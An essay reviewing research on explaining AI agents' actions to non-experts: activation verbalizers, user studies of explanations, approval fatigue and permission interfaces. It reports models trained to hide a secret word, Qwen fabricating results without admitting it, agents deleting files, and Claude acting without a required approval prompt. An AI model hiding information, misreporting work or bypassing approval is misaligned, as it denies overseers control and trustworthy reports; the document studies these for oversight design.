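Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Agents' reports might become vague in the same way if developers penalized only false claims. Adding the reward only briefly at the end of training worked better.

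The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each activation needs about 500 tokens of description (a token is a word or part of one), so describing every point in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts much longer than that, and the transcript of an agent that has measured 61 folders could easily be longer. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. These demands rule out constant use. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed for long transcripts by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average, but this can hide something that appears at only one point.

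A developer may not need a new verbalizer for every customized version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused existing verbalizers on lightly modified models, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of these models.

Similar experiments give some evidence that a verbalizer does more than guess at the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The visible text was the same for all three, but the verbalizer's descriptions differed according to the secret. They stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

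### What was in mind and what decided the matter

Even a description with no false details might not explain why the model made a choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful round trip shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, which it could do without explaining what the activation is for. The rabbit experiment gives stronger evidence than the round trip, because editing the text changed what the model wrote. But the researchers showed this for a few examples, and a description can get a good training score without passing such a test.

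Bazzani and Mossing tested a question similar to the one about the word "old". They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A second model then judged whether the square was the cause, using a verbalizer's description of Qwen's activity. The second model's performance improved early in the verbalizer's training, but further training didn't help, and neither did any of the researchers' improvements to the method.

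They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite related work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which such descriptions were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

This can be reconciled with the 83.4% that Qwen achieved in Li and colleagues' hint task, because the trained model there could read the whole question and work out what it would answer without the hint, while a verbalizer receives only the activity from one moment. For the owner's question about why the agent picked this folder, training currently looks more promising than translation.

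Translation seems better suited to catching an agent that knows its report is false. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activity contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to be useful for comparing versions of the method. Still, an interface could in principle run a check like this on the agent's final report and warn the owner to look at the log. Checking only the final report would take far less computation than describing the whole session.

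### Research tools for now

Both routes are still research tools, and no consumer product appears to show users their output. The training experiments tried to explain the behaviour of GPT-4o, its smaller version, and other models that mostly had about 8 billion parameters. None of the experiments tested an agent that acts on someone's files. Anthropic uses the descriptions in audits before it releases a model, where trained researchers read them for themes and check their findings by other methods. Li and colleagues likewise say that people should verify trained self-explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, but the laptop's owner can't carry out either kind of check.

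Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is probably the nearest thing to a public display. On this demonstration page, anyone can chat with an open Llama or Gemma model and read descriptions of its activations. According to the page, these descriptions can be "unexpected or incorrect".

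## Do people judge an AI better when it explains itself?

Even if the laptop's agent could report its real reason for every deletion, the owner would still have to decide whether to press "Allow". Researchers have tested whether explanations improve such decisions but often mix up three outcomes.

Trust is what people say about a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement is how often they accept what it proposes. Discrimination is how well they tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose an agent proposes ten deletions, five of them sensible and five disastrous:

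| Explanation | Sensible ones approved | Disastrous ones approved | Agreement | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Persuasive | 5 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Useful | 4 | 1 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A study that measured only agreement would rank the persuasive explanation first and the useful one last.

Ratings can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites an experiment on ordering blood before operations, in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations written for clinicians higher than raw charts on acceptance, trust and usability. Those ratings don't measure whether the doctors ordered the right amount of blood.

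### Hard exam questions, half of them answered wrongly

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, directly measured how well people can tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves.

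Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model
- a one-sided argument that the answer was right
- arguments for and against the answer

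The paper reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, these determine how often people accepted wrong ones:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
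|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| One-sided argument | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The paper also gives acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by up to 1.4 points.)

These figures don't fully support the paper's abstract, which calls traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative" and says that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace judged as many answers correctly as people who saw the arguments for and against. Compared with the answer-only group, the trace group accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones.

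The researchers say in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, that share was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided arguments. In a footnote, they attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation.

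The arguments for and against did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers. For the laptop's owner, this advantage would matter more than the tie in overall accuracy, because approving a disastrous deletion is much worse than refusing a sensible one.

However, the groups were too small to establish it. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if some people tend to accept everything. The drop from 53% to 47% and the rise to 58% could both easily be chance. The clearest difference, at a little over twice its standard error, is that people accepted more right answers when they saw the trace. The results section includes no significance tests.

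Sarkar, like Herrewijnen and colleagues, suggested that models should give arguments on each side, but this study only weakly supports the idea. In its example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, so the argument against its answer could only list mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. If an agent produced objections like that before every deletion, its owner would soon learn to skip them.

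People were poor judges of which text told them how R1 had reached its answer. They said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand this, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written that argument from the question and answer alone, so it contained no information about R1's process.

A trace that people find unhelpful could still help them judge an answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A muddled trace may have made them suspect that something was wrong, and a tidy summary could remove that clue.

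### Flawed reasoning and welcome verdicts

The exam study asked people whether an answer was right, while *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked whether the reasoning was sound. Each of its 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its moral verdict. Some of the reasoning had no flaws. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail.

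Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). Reporting an error was less strongly correlated with agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). People who missed a flaw rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as people who had read flawless reasoning (3.23). Those who noticed the flaw rated their trust at 1.99.

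The researchers paired every situation with both verdicts, one that matched the answer in a published set of moral scenarios and one that contradicted it. Participants mostly agreed with the matching verdicts. This is how often they reported an error:

| Reasoning | Verdict matched | Verdict contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
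| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People missed more flaws when the verdict was one they tended to share, but they also raised fewer false alarms. With those verdicts, they reported errors 51 points more often when the reasoning contained a contradiction than when it was flawless. With other verdicts, the gap was 55 points. For missing steps, the gaps were 27 and 21 points. So an unwelcome verdict seems to have made people more willing to report errors without making them much better at finding them. Park and colleagues also say their results don't show that agreement makes people pay less attention.

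The type of flaw mattered more. Averaged over both verdicts, people noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to think of a missing step themselves. This is a problem for the laptop's owner, because the explanation would leave out the most important fact about the deletion, which is that the agent never looked for copies.

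AI models also struggled with missing steps. When asked simply to find errors, a model caught 31% of them. When given a list of error types to look for, it caught 79%, with the same rate of false alarms. People might also benefit from such a list, which an interface could display as fixed text (for example, "Has the agent checked for copies?"), but the study did not test this.

Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used words like "definitely" and 50.4% of the time when it used words like "might". Trust barely changed. These averages appear to include reasoning with no errors, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms.

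### "This move is the most advantageous"

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared informative explanations with ones that contain no information, in a study of people learning two chess tactics. When a learner chose a wrong move in a practice puzzle, the program recommended the best one. Some learners saw only the recommendation. Others also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote both kinds themselves, so the study tested the effect of an explanation's content, not how well an AI writes one.

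The learners then solved test puzzles without help. The score rewarded speed and few mistakes:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Each puzzle took two correct moves to solve. The average score was 0.129 after informative explanations, equivalent to a perfect solution in 30 seconds. It was 0.102 after empty explanations, equivalent to 48 seconds, and 0.110 after no explanation, equivalent to about 41 seconds. Scores after informative explanations were significantly higher than after empty ones, but not significantly higher than after none.

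The learners' ratings did not reflect the difference in what they learned, so a survey alone would have missed it. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in their ratings of explanatory power, which were, if anything, slightly lower for informative explanations.

Shymanski and colleagues also claim that almost any explanation increases satisfaction. Their results don't support this, since people who saw empty explanations were no more satisfied than people who saw none. The researchers suggest the explanations may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could also have missed moderate differences.

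The laptop's explanation, "You asked for space," is also empty, and this evidence suggests that asking owners whether they liked it wouldn't reveal that.

### A conversation or a dashboard

None of these studies compared fixed displays with ones that respond to the user. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest direct comparison, in which 306 people judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then again after seeing an AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The other four groups could also use the same five kinds of explanation, including which facts about the applicant mattered most and what change would have reversed the advice.

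The dashboard group found these under tabs. Two groups used a chat in which they chose questions from buttons and menus. For one of those groups, the chat also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which selected an explanation and described it in its own words. The dashboard isn't quite a static annotation because software computes its charts for each applicant, but its layout and the questions it can answer are fixed.

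| Interface | Final decisions right | Kept a right decision against wrong advice | Dropped a wrong decision for right advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 min |
| Chat using the person's reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 min |

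Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct decision when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 chat had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's. Explanations also seemed to help people correct their own mistakes, although only the basic button chat was significantly better than advice alone. These effects partly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who followed all of the AI's advice would have got 70% right, more than any group did.

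The paper's tests don't support its abstract's claim that conversation gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did. Neither understanding nor trust differed significantly between the dashboard and the button chats. People who used the GPT-4 chat were significantly worse than the other explanation groups at identifying the facts that had the most influence on the AI.

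He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they have seen an explanation of it. That would fit the GPT-4 results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study, and each person's score for resisting bad advice is based on at most three applicants. The result needs repeating before anyone concludes that fluent chat is worse than charts.

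*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary experiment, comes closer to comparing static and generated text. In the experiment, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately weak model. Everyone saw the same charts of how the weather, the time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. One group could read questions and answers written in advance, and the other could ask an AI assistant.

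People practised on 16 cases, with feedback after each, and then made new predictions without help from either source. Their predictions were off by 99 bike rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The two groups did equally well, but neither used its help much, and with only 42 people the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group without help, so people may have beaten the model because they learned from the feedback, or because they already knew that fewer people cycle in strong wind, while the weak model predicted the opposite.

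In a study with only five participants, Barbu and colleagues compared an AI assistant with a dashboard for explaining predictions of heart disease. Participants found the assistant easier to start using, while the dashboard let them see more at once. All three who were interviewed wanted a combination of the two.

The assistant's design may be more useful than the result. The language model selects which calculations to run and generates a description of each one beforehand, but it never receives their output. Software displays the output in prewritten templates, so the model can't misreport a number or make a weak result sound convincing. On the laptop, the agent could offer to look for copies, and a template could then show how many the agent found.

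*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared chat with dashboards for looking up industrial data, which is a different task from explaining an AI's decisions. Chat reduced people's mental workload and was more efficient for easier tasks, but these advantages shrank as tasks became more complex.

### Less trust, the same reliance

If a chat can make people too trusting, showing the evidence in more detail might make them more careful. PaperTrail, a tool for researchers, breaks an AI's answer into claims and matches each with claims and evidence in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims that the papers make but the answer leaves out, which could help people notice omissions they usually miss.

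Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the PaperTrail interface with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source passages.

PaperTrail lowered average trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, which was a significant difference. Reliance was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which was not. The researchers calculated it from the number of word changes needed to turn the AI's text into the person's final version:

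reliance = 1 − (word changes) / (length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The participants apparently became more sceptical but edited about as much as before.

This doesn't necessarily mean they ignored their doubts. Someone who checks a text carefully and finds it correct should leave it alone, and someone who rewrites it badly would count as relying on it less. One participant made no edits but asked questions to check the text's accuracy. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure whether the final texts contained fewer errors, so we can't tell from the study whether PaperTrail improved people's judgment.

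The conditions also discouraged checking. Participants were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and one wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Responses were slow, and participants rated PaperTrail significantly less usable than the ordinary interface.

### When checking is worth the effort

Some researchers reply that explanations help when they make checking cheaper than accepting, and that most explanations don't. Palod and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* on how closely an explanation's usefulness depends on whether people can verify the answer. A simple version of the idea is that people should check a proposal when

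c < p × L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, and L is the loss from accepting it if it is. (This assumes that a check always finds the error.)

Suppose the laptop's owner would pay $500 to avoid losing the videos, and thinks there is a 2% chance that these are the only copies. Checking is then worth up to $10 of effort. Finding and searching the external drive may seem like more trouble than that. Clicking a button to see a list of the drive's files would take a few seconds, so the owner would probably do it.

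The sentence "you have copies of all these videos on your external drive" could reduce the owner's estimate of the risk from 2% to 0.1% without making checking any easier. Checking would then seem worth only 50 cents of effort, even though the actual risk to the videos had not changed. An explanation can therefore encourage checking by lowering c or discourage it by lowering the owner's estimate of p.

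This fits several results. The loan explanations described how the AI had weighed the facts, but people had no easy way to check whether it had weighed them correctly, and the explanations mostly made them agree with the AI more. Talking to the GPT-4 assistant also took almost twice as long as using the dashboard. People caught most contradictions in the moral reasoning, which they could find just by reading, but missed most omissions, which took more thought to find. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which the exam study and PaperTrail both cite, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced reliance on wrong ones.

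The exam study fits this account less well. It used problems that people couldn't check, so explanations should have done little for accuracy. People were slightly more accurate with each of the four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, though the groups were too small to show that any kind really helped. If the improvement is real, people can learn something from an explanation without verifying it, for instance from how muddled its reasoning looks. When participants said they already knew the answer, those who saw no explanation judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly, more than any group that saw one. This is to be expected if they could check the answers themselves, but these subgroups were very small.

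The chess study doesn't test the account because the recommended moves were always right. PaperTrail was meant to make checking easier, but people edited no more than before. This result may not contradict the account, because PaperTrail was slow and cluttered and might not have made checking easier in practice.

That defence makes the account hard to disprove, because whenever an explanation fails to help, supporters can say that checking still took too much effort. A fairer test would measure how long people take to verify a claim with each interface, use those times to predict where explanations should help, and then check the predictions in an experiment. It would also need people to oversee an agent that is about to act, as in the studies of Magentic-UI and approval interfaces, instead of judging exam answers or loan applications.

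## How much should a non-expert be shown, and when?

Few owners would read all 61 folder measurements in the laptop agent's log. A summary such as "I checked your folders and found some old videos" takes two seconds to read but leaves out that the agent never looked for copies. The agent could ask for permission at every step, but by the thirtieth request the owner would be clicking "Allow" without reading. Researchers have tested several compromises, often on people who work with software and rarely on people like the laptop's owner.

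### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of Magentic-UI in February 2026. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

In the first study, people used the ordinary interface, which describes each action in text beside screenshots of the browser. They ran three tasks at once, because much of an agent's appeal is that its user can do something else while it works. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and they didn't arrive at the right answer either. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this "kinda defeats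 the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 complained that the trace of the agent's actions was wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand:

- Flowchart: the agent's main actions in order.
- Citations: a short text in which claims and actions link to highlighted screenshots.
- Specification: a checklist of what the answer has to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

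Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used these summaries to judge finished tasks. They could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

Each summary covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments also suggest a reason for the flowchart's poor result. Six people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. On the laptop, "measured the folders, listed old-exports, proposed deleting it" also looks reasonable, and a flowchart has no natural place to show a step the agent skipped. A specification can list "copies exist elsewhere" as a requirement and mark it as unverified.

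The third study tested a combined design on 12 new people. The design added a specification to the full trace and linked each item in the specification to the relevant steps and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted this. Each person judged four answers with the new design and four with a copy of the original interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

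The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which compares a change with the normal variation in the results:

g ≈ (average with the new design − average with the original) / (standard deviation)

People took 230 seconds on average to catch an error with the new design and 271 with the original, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples, is about −0.65. The size of this effect is between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8).

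| Measure | Original | New design | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The 41-second saving applies only when people correctly rejected a wrong answer. Across all answers, they saved about 12 seconds. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so neither improvement is certain.

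Even the small rise in accuracy makes the new design look better than it was. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two right answers with the original and none with the new design. With the new design, they caught errors a little sooner and felt surer about the 11 they missed.

The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers placed them based on the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. The labels that Vineis and colleagues derive from execution traces have the same weakness, because an agent's unchecked claim can count as evidence.

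Participants had an open browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

### The same facts, arranged around the consequence

Magentic-UI's users checked work the agent had finished. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media instead decided whether to let an agent act.

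In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name seems harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

Each volunteer made 12 decisions, which gives 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe because they broke the user's instructions. Groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

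- Short description: a sentence about what the agent wants to do.
- Exact arguments: the description plus the details of the call, such as the file and the recipient.
- Full log: all of that plus the user's original instructions and every earlier event, in order of time.
- Consequence view: the same facts as the full log, rearranged. The user's instruction comes first, word for word. Just above the buttons, a statement tells the reader that the attachment came from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. The screen highlights the events behind this statement, and the reader can open them.

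| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Workload comes from a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more effort.

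Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the further gain from rearranging them is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the decisions, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence view but found it almost as tiring as the log. It seems to have saved them from working out how the events fit together, though they still had to read the evidence.

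The consequence view didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. The researchers suggest that one statement may be too short to explain such a chain. They also didn't test what happens when the statement is wrong. A fluent false statement directly above the button could do more harm than an unread log.

In real use, unsafe requests would be much rarer. Suppose only 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are unsafe. At the rates in this study, users would stop about three more of them with the consequence view than with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend almost five more hours deciding. The benefit could be even smaller, since people who see mostly harmless requests tend to pay less attention. The extra refusals and time might be justified for permanent deletions,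 but hardly for every request to read a file.

### When people stop reading

Researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on "YOLO mode", in which the agent stops asking. In 31, the approval prompt had given the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

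These numbers don't measure how often approval fatigue causes harm. The reports came from places such as GitHub, social media and product forums, where people write about things that went wrong and rarely mention the times they read a prompt carefully and refused it.

In the October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered survey questions on permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people the researchers interviewed had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

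Self-reports like these call for some caution, and they don't entirely agree. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also cites the fact that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts as a sign of fatigue, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In the approval study, volunteers who saw only the short description approved 92% of the harmless requests in a session of about 20 minutes. If nearly all of Claude Code's requests are harmless, attentive users might also approve about 93%. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how often people approve harmful requests, and whether that rate rises as they see more prompts.

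Practitioners already choose what to look at closely. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. 42% sometimes skipped reasoning traces or read them less closely because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. An interface could help by making some of these choices for them, as long as it selects the right things.

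### Ways to show less

Designers have proposed at least five ways to do this, with very different amounts of evidence.

| Design | On the laptop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short statement, details on request | "This permanently deletes 214 videos. I haven't looked for copies", with a button that opens the log | Tested on technology employees and on volunteers; gains uncertain |
| The user's own instruction beside the action | "You asked: free up some disk space", above the buttons | Tested only together with other changes |
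| Text only at consequential steps | Nothing for the 61 measurements, a prompt for the deletion | Intermediate checks saved time; effect on missed errors unclear |
| Role labels on steps | "Researcher: measured 61 folders" | Untested |
| Fixed label for routine actions, generated text for exceptions | "Read-only" for measuring, a composed explanation for deleting | Case studies only |

Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted an overview they could scan, with details underneath, but five of them did not open all the screenshots that supported a claim. An owner who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to request the details, so the words "permanently" and "I haven't looked for copies" belong in the short statement. The folder sizes can stay in the log.

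In the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers prepared the summaries themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would do with summaries written by a model. Agents' reports already leave out most of what the agents did, and a model might omit the fact that matters.

Showing the user's own instruction takes less computing and is safer, because software can copy it without calling a model. It also guards against a problem that Zhong and colleagues found in 28 of their reports, where the model could no longer read an earlier instruction because it had dropped out of the available text. A user who had typed "only delete videos I have copies of" an hour earlier would see those words again beside the approval request. The approval study can't show how much this helps, because the instruction and the full log first appeared together in the same interface. It would also be less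 help to the laptop's owner, who asked only to free up space and set no limits on what could be deleted.

### Labels for an agent's roles

Jang and Sundar propose labelling each step with the role the agent is playing. They use four roles from research on communication: Converser for talking to the user, Curator for selecting information, Co-Author for helping someone write, and Creator for producing content for the public. In one of their examples, an agent handling a product launch gathers news about competitors under the label "Curator". That label might prompt the user to check the sources, while "Co-Author" might prompt them to check that a draft says what they meant.

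No user study has tested this idea, and the roles don't cover everything an agent does. The four labels describe acts of communication, so none of them fits the laptop's most important step, deleting a folder. "Deletes files" would be a clearer label for that step than a new role such as "Remover".

Role labels could also have the opposite of their intended effect. Jang and Sundar warn that people may trust a result more if they believe a specialist produced it, so a label like "File Safety Specialist" could make the owner less likely to check, even if the specialist is the same model with a different prompt.

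They also suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. They cite research in which people who could adjust the length and tone of an AI's answers felt more in control, but that isn't evidence that those people made better decisions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study by Yan that is less encouraging about leaving such choices to users. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. When users could set standing rules, they chose "ask" for most of them, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked.

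The setting most useful to a beginner may therefore be a good default. Before the first accident, the laptop's owner is unlikely to know which explanations are safe to turn off.

### Choosing the moments

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use existing agents. Most dealt with errors by confirming whether the result was right, going back through the steps to find the mistake, correcting it, and having the agent redo everything after it. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant also said that if every step needed a check, "I'd rather do it myself."

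The problem with checking only at the end is that errors accumulate. If each step independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 23% after five steps and 64% after twenty. In a twenty-step task, an error at step two also spoils the eighteen steps that follow, so checking late means more work to redo, while checking after every step wastes time on steps that went well. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimize the expected total time.

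A study of 48 people compared intermediate checks chosen by a model with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Minimizing time is the wrong goal in the laptop case. In the model, people can fix a mistake by redoing the work, but they can't undo a permanent deletion. A check just before the deletion would be worthwhile even if it slowed the task down.

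The user-experience researcher Yocco, in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, gives more weight to this difference. Yocco sorts actions by their impact and by whether the user can undo them:

| | The user can undo it | The user can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Act, and leave a brief notice or log entry (renaming a file) | Confirm, with a simple undo option (archiving an email) |
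| High impact | Act, notify the user and keep a trail to review (sending a draft to a client) | Explain first and ask for permission (deleting a server) |

Two of the examples seem to be in the wrong column. People can usually move an archived email back to the inbox, but they can't take back a draft once the client has read it. Designers who use this method will have to sort far more than four actions, and every mistake either adds a needless prompt or removes a necessary one.

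Even a careful sorting can go out of date. For example, if the owner erased the original footage, old-exports would become the only copy. A cautious developer could ignore impact and ask about every permanent deletion, while letting the agent move files to the trash with only a fixed label and an "Undo" button. The interface would then use static annotations for routine actions and generated explanations only for the cases that need them.

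Yocco's evidence for selective display comes from consulting work. An insurance company's AI agent recorded more than 50 events for each claim, while customers saw only "Calculating Claim Status". The design team replaced this with messages about three steps: assessing the photos of the damage, reading the police report and checking the policy. According to Yocco, customers regained their confidence even though the wait was just as long. There was no comparison group, and the messages could have restored confidence whether or not the agent assessed the claims well.

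Making more actions reversible can also reduce prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to access something sensitive, such as a password file, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary setup and needed fewer interactions with the user.

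This moves much of the reading to a single review at the end. If the agent has changed 300 files, the owner faces another long list, and the Magentic-UI studies show how easily people miss things in such lists. Another drawback on the laptop is that deletions don't free any space until the owner approves them.

### What silence means

Users of an interface that shows less have to know what it means when nothing appears. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot with a tool set to "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log showed that the system had marked the tool call as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they found no way to make Claude ask every time.

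A prompt about the draft might have wasted the user's time, since a draft is fairly harmless. But a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that if no prompt appears, nothing needing approval has happened. An interface that skips some prompts could state its rule in fixed text, such as "I'll ask before I delete anything permanently", and have ordinary software enforce it.

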